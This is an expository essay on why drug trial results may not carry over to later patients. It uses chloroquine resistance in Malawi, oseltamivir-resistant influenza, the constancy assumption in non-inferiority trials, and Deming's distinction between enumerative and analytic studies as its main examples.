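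Whether the rise in resistance counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on whether the trial recorded resistance. Suppose the original trial had 2,000 patients, and a laboratory tested every infection for resistance. Drug A cured 1,805 of the 1,900 susceptible infections and 20 of the 100 resistant ones. The later rise in resistance is then covariate shift, and the two cure rates can be reweighted by the new shares of susceptible and resistant infections: 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 20% = 50%. This gives the right answer without a new trial, but less precisely than the original result. The 20% comes from only 100 patients and now has a weight of 0.60, so the predicted rate has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the original 91%.

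If nobody tested for resistance, the same rise in resistance is concept shift, because patients with the same age, fever and parasite count used to recover 91% of the time and now recover 50%. The old data can't be used to correct for this. Drug A failed in 175 of the 2,000 patients, 80 with resistant infections and 95 with susceptible ones, but the two groups can't be told apart without a laboratory test.

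Reweighting also assumes that the two cure rates stay the same, which is less likely when the patients change. Chico, Pittrof and colleagues (2008), in *Azithromycin-chloroquine and the intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in pregnancy*, cite a study from Ghana in which one malaria treatment failed within 28 days in 32 of 88 children but in only 2 of 52 women who had been pregnant several times. The failure rates differ by more than four standard errors. Adults who have had malaria many times are partly immune, so a drug can look much better in them than in small children, whatever the share of resistant parasites.

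### Chloroquine in Malawi

Chloroquine was the standard malaria drug for much of the twentieth century because it was cheap, fast-acting and safe in pregnancy. Resistance in *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths, reached Africa by the end of the 1970s, according to *Once Effective Anti-Malaria Drug Shows Promise Again in Africa* from NIAID, the US government's infectious disease research institute. In 1993 Malawi became the first African country to give up the drug, replacing it with a combination of sulfadoxine and pyrimethamine, known as SP.

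It is hard to say how badly chloroquine was failing by then. Chico and Chandramohan (2011), in *Azithromycin plus chloroquine*, put the 1993 failure rate at up to 57.8% but do not say how it was measured. Mwendera, de Jager and colleagues (2016), in *Malaria research and its influence on anti-malarial drug policy in Malawi*, reviewed the earlier studies. In 1984, 57% of children on the full dose still had parasites in their blood after seven days, and in 1985, 41% did. A 1990 study that followed children for 28 days found failure in 82%.

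The apparent trend in chloroquine's performance depends on which results are compared. The 57% from 1984 and the 57.8% from 1993 suggest that it held steady for nine years, while the 41% and the 82% suggest a collapse, but neither comparison is reliable. The drop from 57% to 41% could be chance, because the 1985 figure comes from only 39 children and the gap is less than two standard errors. The 82% includes children whose parasites disappeared and then returned within four weeks, whom a seven-day test would have counted as cured. Bloland, Lackritz and colleagues (1993), who ran the 1990 study, report in *Beyond Chloroquine* that symptoms came back after a median of 13.5 days in the Malawian children on chloroquine, so the length of follow-up matters a great deal.

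The government had kept chloroquine after the 1984 study because the alternatives cost more and were harder to obtain. Laboratories can detect chloroquine resistance without treating anyone by testing parasites for K76T, a mutation in the gene *pfcrt*. After the government switched drugs, this mutation became rarer through the 1990s, and by 2001 researchers could no longer find it. That year chloroquine also cleared the parasites of all 63 adults in a small trial, but these adults had no symptoms and were partly immune, so the trial was a fairly easy test of the drug.

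In 2005, Laufer, Thesing and colleagues ran a harder test, in children who were ill. They randomly assigned 210 children in Blantyre to chloroquine or SP, the drug that had replaced it, and followed them for 28 days (*Return of chloroquine antimalarial efficacy in Malawi*, 2006). Chloroquine failed in 1 of 80 children and SP in 71 of 87. The published cumulative efficacy is 99% for chloroquine (95% interval 93% to 100%) and 21% for SP (13% to 30%). The simple share of children cured by SP is slightly lower, at 18% (16 of 87).

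Chance can't account for the recovery of chloroquine. If the drug still failed in 58% of children, the probability of at most one failure among 80 would be below 1 in 10²⁸. Even a true failure rate of 10% would produce a result this good in only about one in 460 trials.

These calculations treat the children as a random sample, which they were not. The clinic may have seen children who would have recovered anyway, or the researchers may have scored the outcomes generously. The SP group is good evidence against both possibilities, since children were assigned to it at random and SP failed in four out of five of them. The comparison also covers only the 167 children whose treatment and follow-up went according to the protocol. Even if all 43 of the others had taken chloroquine and it had failed in every one of them, it would still have cured 79 of 123 children, or 64%.

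The 1990 study also used both drugs, though only 37 children took SP, and its results were almost the reverse of the 2005 trial's.

| Children in Malawi, followed for 28 days | Success with chloroquine | Success with SP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 18% | 70% |
| 2005 | 99% | 18% |

The scoring probably differed between the studies. A child can catch a new infection within 28 days. Chico and Chandramohan list the 2005 results as corrected for this by genetic tests, but the review of the 1990 study mentions no correction, so some of the failures in that study may have been new infections. This would not explain why so many children still had parasites on day seven in 1984 and 1985, since a new infection would hardly have had time to show by then. It also would not explain the decline of SP.

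The difference between the two drugs' cure rates did not hold for later patients, although such a difference is usually safer to rely on than either rate alone. Anyone who used the 1990 difference to choose a drug for children in 2005 would have chosen the wrong one.

Chloroquine's recovery lasted for at least a few more years. In *A Longitudinal Trial Comparing Chloroquine as Monotherapy or in Combination*, Laufer, Thesing and colleagues (2012) enrolled children between February 2007 and August 2008 and gave one group of 160 chloroquine alone each time they fell ill with malaria over a year. The drug cured all 135 first episodes with a known outcome. Another 16 children finished the treatment but had no known outcome, and if the drug had failed in all of them, the cure rate would have been 89%. The cure rate for later episodes was 97.9%.

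The true failure rate can be above zero even when no failures are observed. When an event occurs in none of n independent cases, the 95% upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 0.05. For 135 children this is 2.2%. The results of the two trials, 1 failure in 80 and none in 135, are therefore compatible. A single failure assigned at random among these 215 children would have a 37% chance of being in the smaller group.

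### Why susceptible parasites came back

Chico and Chandramohan describe genetic evidence that susceptible parasites had survived in people who carried the infection without symptoms and so had little reason to take chloroquine. Susceptible parasites could therefore return without resistant ones changing back. The resistance mutation seems to put the parasite at a disadvantage without chloroquine, so once most people stopped taking the drug, the susceptible survivors multiplied faster. Chico and colleagues point out that this happened even though private sellers still stocked chloroquine.

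The formula for drug A can be applied to the population before the switch. According to *Cross sectional study to determine chloroquine resistance among Plasmodium falciparum clinical isolates*, more than 85% of the parasites in Malawi had carried the mutation. If the resistant share was 85%, the cure rate for susceptible infections 99% and the overall cure rate in 1993 42%, then the cure rate c for resistant infections follows from 0.15 × 99% + 0.85 × c = 42%, which gives about 32%. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it fits a remark by Mwanza, Joshi and colleagues (2016), in *The return of chloroquine-susceptible Plasmodium falciparum malaria in Zambia*, that the marker of resistance is usually much more common than treatment failure.

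The 99% cure rate was measured after Malawi had officially stopped using chloroquine. In NIAID's account, Miriam Laufer warned that if Malawi reintroduced the drug too early as a routine treatment, people or mosquitoes from Mozambique and Zambia, where resistance was still common, would very likely bring resistant parasites back. Returning to routine use because of the high cure rate could therefore have lowered that rate. The researchers wanted any future treatment to combine chloroquine with another drug, because a parasite is less likely to become resistant to two drugs at once.

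### Countries where resistance persisted

Malawi's experience might suggest that a country can make a drug effective again by not using it for ten years. This more or less worked in Zambia. Mwanza and colleagues report that the resistance mutation was present in 95% of samples in 2001, two years before the country replaced chloroquine, and in 26% in 2006. They found it in none of 302 samples collected between 2010 and 2013, so its true prevalence was probably below 1%. The later samples came from pregnant women in one northern district and the earlier ones from other regions, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 95% to zero.

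On the coast of Kenya, the change was much slower. The mutation's frequency fell from around 95% in 1993 to 60% in 2006, seven years after withdrawal, according to *Chloroquine resistance before and after its withdrawal in Kenya*. That fall is too large to be due to chance, since it would be more than four standard errors even with only 50 samples in each year, but most parasites were still resistant. In Khartoum, resistance was 72.7% in 2007 and 80% in a later study. The later sample was small, so this is weak evidence of a rise, but it suggests that resistance had persisted.

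A national average can hide large differences between sites. Overall, 26.3% of *Plasmodium* samples taken in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2017 carried the mutation, but *Genomic profiling of drug resistance markers in Plasmodium falciparum samples* gives 4.3% for Kabondo and 93.6% for Rutshuru. At these levels of resistance, the hypothetical drug A would cure 92% of patients in Kabondo and 25% in Rutshuru. At the national average it would cure 75%, so a planner who looked only at that average would choose drug B everywhere, including Kabondo, where A is better.

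Ethiopia is also hard to summarize with a single number. *Rising of antimalarial drug resistance Pfmdr1 N86Y and Pfcrt K76T gene* pools Ethiopian studies and puts the mutation's prevalence at 75%. Most of the Ethiopian studies cited in *Clinical isolates of uncomplicated falciparum malaria from high and low malaria transmission* found the mutation in practically every parasite, but one found that 84.1% of parasites lacked it. In Angola, *Geographical Variation in Antimalarial Drug Resistance Marker Prevalence* reports the mutation in 19.1% of samples overall, with more than half in two northern provinces and less than a tenth near the borders with Namibia and Zambia.

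Continued use of chloroquine elsewhere is one likely reason Malawi and Zambia differed from the rest. In many countries people went on buying it privately long after the official change. Mwanza and colleagues also stress how often people catch malaria. Where infections are very common, many go untreated, and susceptible parasites survive in them. In Southeast Asia malaria is rarer, resistance became fixed, and too few susceptible parasites were left to multiply once policy changed. Laboratory tests are consistent with this. *Persistence of chloroquine resistance alleles in malaria endemic countries* reports that in southern Thailand, 14 years after the change of policy, it still took an average of 129 nanomoles of chloroquine per litre to halve parasite growth, compared with about 20 in Kenya in 2013.

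These explanations are plausible, but researchers worked them out after the fact, and countries differ in many other ways. Nobody could have used the Blantyre trial to predict what later happened in Ethiopia.

### Resistant seasonal influenza, 2007 to 2009

In malaria, resistance tends to follow use of the drug. It was less predictable in seasonal H1N1 influenza, which circulated until the 2009 pandemic virus replaced it. In the winter of 2006–07, under 1% of these viruses in the United States resisted oseltamivir. The next winter, 142 of 1,155 (12.3%) were resistant, Nila Dharan and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2009. They also found resistance in 264 of 268 viruses from the first months of the following winter, and the share for that whole season was over 99%.

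These rises are clear in a statistical test, whereas the pandemic virus's later rise from 0.5% to 1.0% was borderline. If the true rate in 2007–08 had still been 1%, we would expect about 12 resistant viruses among 1,155, with a standard error of 3.4. The observed number was 142, almost 40 standard errors higher. The next rise is about 70 standard errors.

State laboratories chose which viruses to send, so the sampling was not random here either. Resistant viruses were found in 24 of 45 states in 2007–08, and a different mix of states could have changed the 12.3% resistance rate by several percentage points. A different mix could not have changed the next winter's rate much, because hardly any susceptible viruses were left to oversample.

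Dharan and colleagues found no link between resistance and oseltamivir use. Of the 99 patients with resistant viruses for whom they had information, none reported taking the drug before the specimen was collected. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such patients who had taken it is about 3%. Comparisons between countries agree with this. In the winter of 2007–08, about two thirds of Norway's seasonal H1N1 viruses were resistant, although Norwegians rarely took oseltamivir. In Japan, which used more of it than any other country, the share was under 3%. One winter later, nearly all of Japan's were resistant too.

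Laboratory experiments had shown that the resistance mutation weakened the virus, so many virologists expected it to stay rare. In 2010 Jesse Bloom, Lizhi Gong and David Baltimore showed in *Science* that mutations the virus had acquired earlier offset this weakness. Resistance probably spread because the mutation happened to be in a virus that was successful for other reasons. A health agency that tracked only prescriptions would have had no warning.

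How much resistance mattered to a doctor depended on which influenza viruses were circulating. Seasonal H1N1 caused only about a fifth of American influenza in 2007–08, and resistance was rare in the other types, so roughly 2% of all influenza infections were resistant that winter. When H1N1 became more common the next winter, the CDC advised doctors to use another drug, or to add a second one, for patients who might have it. Then the pandemic virus, which was almost always susceptible, replaced the resistant one, and oseltamivir's older results became a reasonable guide again. Unlike Malawi's parasites, the resistant virus had not regained its susceptibility.

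### Non-inferiority trials and the constancy assumption

Old results about a drug also matter when researchers compare a new drug with it. Where an effective treatment exists, it is usually unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo, so the control group receives the standard drug. A new drug can be useful without being more effective if it has fewer side effects or a shorter course. A non-inferiority trial therefore tests whether the new drug is worse than the standard one by less than a margin M, which the researchers fix beforehand. The new drug passes if the whole 95% interval for its shortfall lies below M.

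Such a trial never compares the new drug with a placebo. To conclude that the new drug works at all, one has to bring in the standard drug's advantage over placebo from earlier trials and assume that it is the same today. This is the constancy assumption. If E is the standard drug's advantage today and d is the new drug's shortfall, then

new drug's advantage over placebo = E − d.

A pass indicates that d is below M, so the new drug beats placebo if E is at least M. If E has dropped below M, a pass no longer guarantees that the new drug beats placebo.

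In an invented case, the standard drug once cured 80% of patients and placebo cured 50%, an advantage of 30 percentage points. The researchers allowed a new drug to be at most 10 points worse than the standard one, so that any drug that passed would keep at least 20 points of that advantage. Since then, the standard drug's advantage over placebo has shrunk to 5 points. The new drug is 6 points worse than the standard one, which is within the margin but makes it 1 point worse than placebo.

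| | Placebo | Standard drug | New drug | New drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the old advantage still held | 50% | 80% | 74% | 24 points better |
| Today | 50% | 55% | 49% | 1 point worse |

With 2,500 patients in each group, the new drug would pass in about four trials out of five, and more often in larger trials. These passes would not be statistical errors, because the new drug really is less than 10 points worse.

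If the standard drug does nothing against resistant infections, its advantage is proportional to the share of infections that are susceptible. An advantage of 30 points when all infections are susceptible falls to 5 points when only one in six is. SP, Malawi's official treatment, cured 18% of children in Blantyre in 2005, so a new drug that cured 10% would have been within a 10-point margin of it.

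A placebo-controlled trial is less likely than a non-inferiority trial to let an ineffective drug onto the market. If the drug has no effect, it does no better than the placebo and the trial fails. In a non-inferiority trial, the two groups also do equally well if neither drug works, but the trial succeeds. ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups that regulators adopted in 2000, calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one its assay sensitivity, and warns that similar results in two active groups do not demonstrate it.

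The drop in the standard drug's cure rate from 80% to 55% in the invented case would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove resistance. The new trial could instead have enrolled sicker patients, of whom only 25% would recover on placebo, and then the drug's advantage over placebo would still be 30 points.

### Safeguards and their limits

The US Food and Drug Administration deals with the problem mainly by being cautious about the margin. Its 2016 guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness*, defines M₁ as the whole effect that the standard drug can be assumed to have in the new trial, and M₂ as the largest loss of that effect that would be medically acceptable. M₂ can't exceed M₁. Researchers usually take M₁ from the low end of the 95% interval of the earlier trials rather than from their average, and may reduce it further if they doubt the effect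 has stayed constant.

In the invented case, the earlier trials put the advantage at 30 points, with an interval from 24 to 36, so M₁ might start at 24. Doubts about constancy might lower it to 18, and the requirement to keep at least half of that would give a margin of 9. This protects patients well against slow change, until the standard drug has lost 70% of its old advantage. It is not enough here, because the true advantage is now 5 points and the new drug, which is 6 points worse than the standard one, still fits within the margin. The size of the discount is a matter of judgement, and the old data can't determine it.

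Under the guidance, the new trial should also resemble the old ones in its patients, doses, other treatments and measures of success. Careful conduct matters more than usual because patients who skip their medicine make the two groups look alike, which makes the new drug more likely to pass. Where a short delay in treatment does no lasting harm, researchers can add a small placebo group and measure the standard drug's current advantage directly. For infections, a cheaper check is to test the microbes from each patient. If most of them resist the standard drug, the comparison shows little about whether the new drug works.

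Non-inferiority trials can reasonably be defended on the grounds that doctors mostly want to know how a new drug compares with the one they now prescribe, and these trials answer that without relying on earlier results. A placebo-controlled trial would often mean leaving patients untreated. Its results can also become outdated, since a doctor who prescribes a drug today because it beat placebo in 1990 is assuming that its effect hasn't changed. And in many diseases nothing comparable to resistance occurs, so a drug's effect may be stable for decades.

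A common fear is that standards will slip over a chain of non-inferiority trials, with each new drug slightly worse than the last and then becoming the standard for the next. Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson simulated such chains in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010) and found that they rarely ended with a useless drug unless the constancy assumption failed. This supports the defence for stable diseases, but it is a warning for antibiotics and malaria drugs, where resistance can make that assumption fail.

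Some statisticians try to update the old estimate instead of discounting it. In 2010, Lei Nie and Guoxing Soon proposed modelling how the standard drug's advantage over placebo varied with patients' characteristics in the earlier trials, then using that model to predict the advantage for patients in the new trial. This is the same reweighting as in the drug A example. If the advantage was 30 points for susceptible infections and zero for resistant ones, and five in six infections are now resistant, the updated advantage is 5 points and a margin of 10 is too wide. The method works only if both the old and the new trials recorded the characteristics that affect the advantage.

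HIV prevention researchers have estimated how often people would become infected today without any preventive drug. In the PURPOSE 1 trial, which Linda-Gail Bekker and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, young women in South Africa and Uganda received either twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir or one of two daily pills. The researchers had first tested 8,094 women for HIV and used a further laboratory test to distinguish recent infections from older ones. They estimated a background rate of 2.41 new infections per 100 women per year from the recent infections.

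None of the 2,134 women on lenacapavir became infected. The rate was 1.69 per 100 women per year on the established pill and 2.02 on the newer one. Compared only with each other, the two pills looked similar, and the established one had worked well in earlier trials among people who took it regularly. But the rate on the newer pill was not clearly below the background rate (the ratio was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.28). Most of the women were not taking their pills regularly, so the protection seen in earlier trials had largely disappeared without any resistance in the virus. The background rate may be inaccurate, because the test for recent infection makes some mistakes and the women who came for screening may have differed from those who joined the trial. Random assignment protects the comparison between the three drugs, but not with the background rate.

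## Why random sampling does not protect a result against later change

Suppose the trial of the invented drug A had used a perfect random sample. The researchers had a complete list of that year's patients, chance picked 400 of them, and the drug cured 91%. Some years later resistance has spread and the drug cures 50%. Better sampling could not have prevented this, for reasons that fit into four premises:

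1. A random sample supports conclusions about the frame it came from.
2. Patients who fall ill later are not in that frame.
3. Applying the result to them requires a further premise, that nothing relevant has changed.
4. A sample taken at one time gives no evidence for that further premise.

If all four are true, random sampling alone can't justify using the 91% for later patients, however large the sample.

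The link between a sample and its frame depends on truly random selection, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to have people scoop 50 beads at a time from a well-stirred box of 800 red and 3,200 white beads, so a scoop should have averaged 10 red beads. *Statistics and Reality* (1998) cites his records, in which the average was between 9.2 and 9.6 with one set of beads and 11.3 with another. Kerridge and Kerridge consider these differences far too big for chance and suspect that the red and white beads differed slightly, perhaps in size or smoothness. Numbering the beads and using a table of random numbers would have avoided the problem.

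Researchers can't draw a random sample of future patients because, as Kerridge and Kerridge point out, nobody knows who will catch typhoid in the future. Who gets treated also depends partly on the trial, because doctors will prescribe a successful drug to people who would not have received it before. However, a sampling frame can include items that will be used later. If a hospital tests 50 vials drawn at random from a locked storeroom, the result also covers the vials it uses from that storeroom next year, unless they deteriorate, because they were in the frame too.

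The premise that nothing relevant has changed is slightly stronger than necessary. The share of left-handed patients can change without affecting the cure rate, and a relevant change is not a problem if one knows its size and can correct for it, as with the reweighting by resistant and susceptible infections. Both cases still require knowing something about the later patients.

A single random sample can't show whether a rate will later change. Two futures could be identical until a trial ends, after which the cure rate stays at 91% in one and falls to 50% in the other. Each possible trial result has the same probability in both futures, so no result is evidence for one over the other. By Bayes' theorem, someone who gave the two futures even odds before the trial should still do so afterwards.

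This reasoning applies to the sample by itself. If a laboratory finds that 5% of the infections already resist the drug, a microbiologist will rightly worry more than if none did. But the microbiologist worries because resistant microbes can multiply when many people take a drug, which the trial did not establish.

### Deming's enumerative and analytic studies

Deming based a classification of statistical studies on this problem. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, observed that a census counts a population as it stood on one date, so for decisions about what to do next it "is only a sample". Deming devoted a 1953 paper to the distinction between describing a population at one date and deciding what to do next. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a review of the field, credits that paper and an earlier one with Stephan for treating the distinction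 explicitly. The fullest statement is in Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975).

An enumerative study guides action on the frame. A buyer who samples a shipload of ore to decide what to offer for it needs to know how much metal is on the ship, not why the ore contains that amount. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the frame, to improve future results. Deming's examples include comparisons of wheat varieties, machines and drugs. A farmer who compares two varieties of wheat cares about next year's harvest rather than the wheat in the experiment.

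A complete count eliminates sampling error, but it settles only questions about the population at the time of the count. Apart from counting errors, a complete count of the population settles how many seats an American state gets in Congress. If researchers gave drug A to every patient in a country for a year and recorded every outcome, there would be no sampling error, but the results would not settle what doctors should prescribe the next year.

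The same figures can serve both purposes. Kerridge and Kerridge discuss a claim that a new policing system had reduced murders in New York by 27%. Counting the murders in each year is an enumerative problem once people agree on what counts as murder. Predicting whether the lower number will last, or whether another city would get the same reduction by copying the system, is an analytic problem.

Deming also claimed that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study. A buyer of ore can decide that overpaying by up to $500 is tolerable and then take enough samples to make a larger overpayment as unlikely as desired. A hospital choosing between two drugs may regret either adopting the new one or keeping the old one, but whether it does depends on future conditions. Deming wrote that the statistician has "only weak conditional formulas" for such cases.

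One can write out what the condition leaves open:

risk of a wrong choice = P(no relevant change) × (risk without a change) + P(relevant change) × (risk after a change).

Suppose a hospital chooses drug A over drug B on the basis of a trial. The risk that B is the better choice is 2% if conditions stay the same and 60% if they change. The total risk is then about 3% if the probability of a change is 1%, and about 25% if that probability is 40%. The trial provides the 2% figure but no information about the probability of a change, which has the larger effect on the total risk here.

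People easily forget that test results hold only for the conditions tested. A large airline once wrote to Deming that nine of its aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. Deming asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. From then on, he required engineers to specify in advance the range of stress they would test, since the results would be valid only within that range.

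### What a larger sample can reduce

The effect of a shift on a result's accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let P₁ be the true cure rate in the year of the trial, P₂ the true rate when someone uses the result, and e the trial's sampling error. The trial reports P₁ + e, so as an estimate of P₂ it is off by (P₁ − P₂) + e. Squaring this gives

(P₁ − P₂)² + 2(P₁ − P₂)e + e².

In a random sample e averages zero, so the middle term disappears on average, and the average of e² is the sampling variance. Therefore

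expected squared error = (P₁ − P₂)² + P₁(1 − P₁)/n,

or the squared shift plus the sampling variance. Only the second part contains n, the number of patients. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) for a trial with a true cure rate of 91%.

| Patients in the trial | Standard error | Typical error if the rate stays at 91% | If it falls to 89% | If it falls to 50% |
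|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points | 3.5 points | 41.1 points |
| 400 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 41.0 points |
| 4,000 | 0.45 points | 0.45 points | 2.1 points | 41.0 points |
| 40,000 | 0.14 points | 0.14 points | 2.0 points | 41.0 points |

Increasing the trial from 400 to 40,000 patients reduces the standard error from 1.4 to 0.14 points but leaves the 41-point error almost unchanged. Small shifts also limit the benefit of large samples. The sampling variance equals the squared shift when n = P₁(1 − P₁)/(P₁ − P₂)². For a drop of two points, this is about 205 patients, and in larger samples most of the expected squared error comes from the shift.

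A larger sample can make a result more misleading because it narrows the confidence interval. With 400 patients, the 95% interval extends 2.8 points to either side of the result. If the cure rate later falls to 89%, the interval still contains the new rate about 71% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with 4,000 patients. The larger trial estimates both the old and new rates better, but a reader who applies its interval to later patients will almost always be wrong.

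Large trials are still useful because they measure the old rate more precisely, which makes a later change easier to notice.

### What a series of samples adds

One objection to the argument is that people rarely rely on a single sample. If a hospital has measured a drug's cure rate every year for ten years and it has barely changed, that is some reason to expect about the same rate next year.

Deming gives an example where relying on past results worked. A railway that hauled pellets of iron ore tested its loaded trains for two years. The number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the average weight of pellets per car, and the weather made little difference from month to month. The railway's engineers and accountants used these findings because they were confident that the pattern would hold for the next year or two. Deming adds that statistical theory could not have predicted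 this. The engineers' confidence seems reasonable because, unlike microbes, which evolve when people use a drug against them, pellets don't adapt to how people load them.

Suppose a sudden drop in the cure rate has the same probability q every year, independently of other years. The probability of ten years without a drop is (1 − q)¹⁰, which is still 5% when q is 26%. Ten years without a drop are therefore compatible with a drop in about one year out of four. Even this weak conclusion assumes that q stays the same from year to year. Assuming that change will be no more frequent than before is more modest than assuming that nothing will change, but it is still an assumption about constancy.

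The more modest assumption can also fail. Oseltamivir resistance became dominant in seasonal H1N1 influenza within two winters, and a long record of low resistance would not have ruled this out.

A series is informative only if the analyst keeps its results in order. Deming points out that swapping any two observations leaves the mean and variance unchanged. Suppose a drug's cure rate falls by one point a year from 95% to 86%, and each year's sample has 400 patients. Someone who pools all ten years gets a sample of 4,000, an average of 90.5% and a standard error of less than half a point. The pooled average is more than four points too high for the latest patients and does not show the decline.

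Others who follow Deming make repeated samples central to analytic work. In *Enumerative and Analytic Studies*, Hunter quotes Lloyd Provost, a writer on quality improvement, who argues that nobody can draw a random sample from a population that keeps shifting. Provost recommends plotting repeated samples over time, for example on control charts, and judging a study by whether its predictions come true. This standard is sensible, but it can be applied only once the outcomes are known.

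### When a comparison survives

Unlike random sampling, random assignment can protect a comparison between two drugs against some later changes. If a change raises or lowers the drugs' cure rates, A and B, by the same amount c, the difference between them stays the same, because (A + c) − (B + c) = A − B. A hospital that only needs to know which drug is better may not care that both rates have changed.

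| | Drug A cures | Drug B cures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the trial | 91% | 80% | A better by 11 points |
| Sicker patients, both rates 10 points lower | 81% | 70% | A better by 11 points |
| Sicker patients, both rates halved | 45.5% | 40% | A better by 5.5 points |
| Resistance to A only | 50% | 80% | B better by 30 points |

Halving both rates shrinks the difference but leaves A the better drug. Resistance to A reverses the order because it affects only A. This reversal happened with chloroquine and SP in Malawi, and random assignment could not have prevented it.

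Deming called the result of a randomised comparison a contribution, though an incomplete one. If patients in one clinic receive two treatments at random and the results differ substantially, researchers can assert, with a calculable probability of being wrong, that the treatments really differ in some way. That remains true even if nobody treats similar patients again.

Deming did not consider a random sample of the whole frame the best design for analytic purposes. Comparing two wheat treatments on plots drawn at random from all the world's arable land would be nearly useless, because the plots would be spread too thinly over different soils and climates. The result would be a world average, which would not show the soils where one treatment is clearly better. Deming thought it wiser to choose a few strongly contrasting conditions and randomise the treatments within each. He cites the German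 statistician Siegfried Koller on strophanthin, a heart drug that works badly in patients who already take digitalis. Knowing about that group is more useful to a doctor than knowing the average effect in all patients with heart failure.

Kerridge and Kerridge trace similar advice to Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who wanted researchers to repeat an experiment under as many different circumstances as they could. In their example, an antibiotic did best in a New York hospital in 1993, and somebody wants to use it in a refugee camp in Zaire in 1997. The bacteria may differ, and the drug may spoil without good refrigerators. Kerridge and Kerridge call the difference between the circumstances of the test and those of use the "inference gap", and recommend testing where the gap is small.

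Sampling in different places can partly make up for the lack of future data. A chloroquine trial at the Congolese sites of Kabondo, where resistance was very low, and Rutshuru, where it was very high, would have given doctors in Kabondo a fair idea of what to expect if resistance reached them. But they could not have learned from it about a form of resistance that did not yet exist anywhere.

### Treating shifts as random

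Some statisticians have tried to make the confidence interval itself account for later or hidden shifts. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, suppose that researchers want to describe one population but draw their random sample from a slightly distorted version of it. One can picture the distortion by dividing the target population into many small groups of equal size. Chance then makes each group somewhat larger or smaller, without favouring any of them.

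Let V be the variance of a single case in the target population and d the strength of the distortion, which is zero if there is none. Under this model the variance of a sample average around the true value in the target population is

(1/n + d² − d²/n) × V.

The 1/n term gives the ordinary sampling variance. As n grows, 1/n and d²/n shrink toward zero, while d² remains. For a cure rate of 91%, V is 0.91 × 0.09 = 0.082. If d is 0.1, the typical error is 3.2 points with 400 patients and 2.9 points with 40,000, whereas the usual formula gives 1.4 and 0.14 points. The squared shift in the earlier result also remained as the sample grew, but d² describes the average size of many possible shifts instead of one known shift.

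The version with a distortion of fixed size is in an appendix. The main theory assumes that the distortion shrinks as the sample grows, so that the two kinds of error stay comparable. Jeong and Rothenhäusler leave the formal study of fixed distortions to later work. The fixed version is more realistic for changes over time, because resistance doesn't spread more slowly when a trial enrols more patients.

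The difficult part is finding d. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that even an infinitely large sample can't distinguish undistorted data from data with one fixed distortion, which confirms the premise that a single sample gives no evidence of constancy. They therefore use several estimates of the same quantity. Suppose there are good medical reasons to think that drug A works equally well in eight districts, and the trial includes 50 patients from each. Sampling error alone would give the eight cure rates a standard deviation of about 4 points. If it is really 8 points, twice as large, the method makes the confidence interval for the overall cure rate about twice as wide, so that it runs from roughly 85% to 97% instead of 88% to 94%. (With only eight districts it should be somewhat wider still, because they give a rough estimate of the spread.)

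Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe another way to estimate the size of the distortion, using known facts about the target population. If the patients in the trial are on average three standard errors older than the target population, that suggests a distortion, and averaging over several such facts gives a better estimate. Both methods require knowledge from outside the sample. The first requires a reason to believe the eight districts would otherwise agree. If the drug really works better in some of them, the interval will usually be too wide.

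The spread of resistance fits this model poorly, because the model assumes that all features of the population are distorted to a similar degree relative to their normal variation. A fall in the cure rate from 91% to 50% is 1.4 times the standard deviation of a single case's outcome. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, an equally strong distortion could be expected to shift their average age by about 20 years. But resistance can spread without any change in patients' ages, so someone who estimates the distortion from age and sex will find none and will not widen the interval.

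In the year of the trial, all eight districts report cure rates near 91% because resistance is still rare everywhere, so their agreement does not reflect the later change. Doubling the width of the interval does not help much, because 50% is still 14 of the enlarged standard errors away from 91%. In the model, a shift is the sum of many small changes in no particular direction, but heavy use of a drug tends to increase resistance.

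None of this contradicts Jeong and Rothenhäusler, who designed the method for small leftover errors in how researchers collect data and warn that intervals may be too narrow or too wide when a shift affects some parts of a population more than others. Their example with real data does not test change over time, because it compares two random halves of the same population. They split the records of 649 Portuguese students and ranked seven factors by their effect on final grades in each half. Combining ten sets of control variables raised the rate at which the halves agreed on the most important factor to 21%, from 10% with one set picked at random.

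Instead of an average shift, one can allow for the worst shift up to a chosen limit. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give the formula for the average of a normally distributed measurement with standard deviation 1. The 95% interval extends

1.96/√n + √(2b)

to either side, where b is the largest shift allowed, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If b is 0.02, the second term is 0.2 at any sample size. With 400 cases the interval extends about 0.30 to either side, and with 40,000 about 0.21. The user has to choose b in advance. A limit generous enough to allow for the fall from 91% to 50% would have produced an interval so wide that it gave almost no guidance on whether to use the drug.

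### How much of Deming's claim survives

The central part of Deming's claim still holds: a sample can't provide the total probability that a decision about future cases will be wrong, because part of that probability depends on changes the sample does not reflect. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, who have tried to calculate it, agree that the distance between the sampled population and the target population can't be quantified without restrictions on the possible shifts. Their methods supply such restrictions, so their results are only as reliable as the restrictions.

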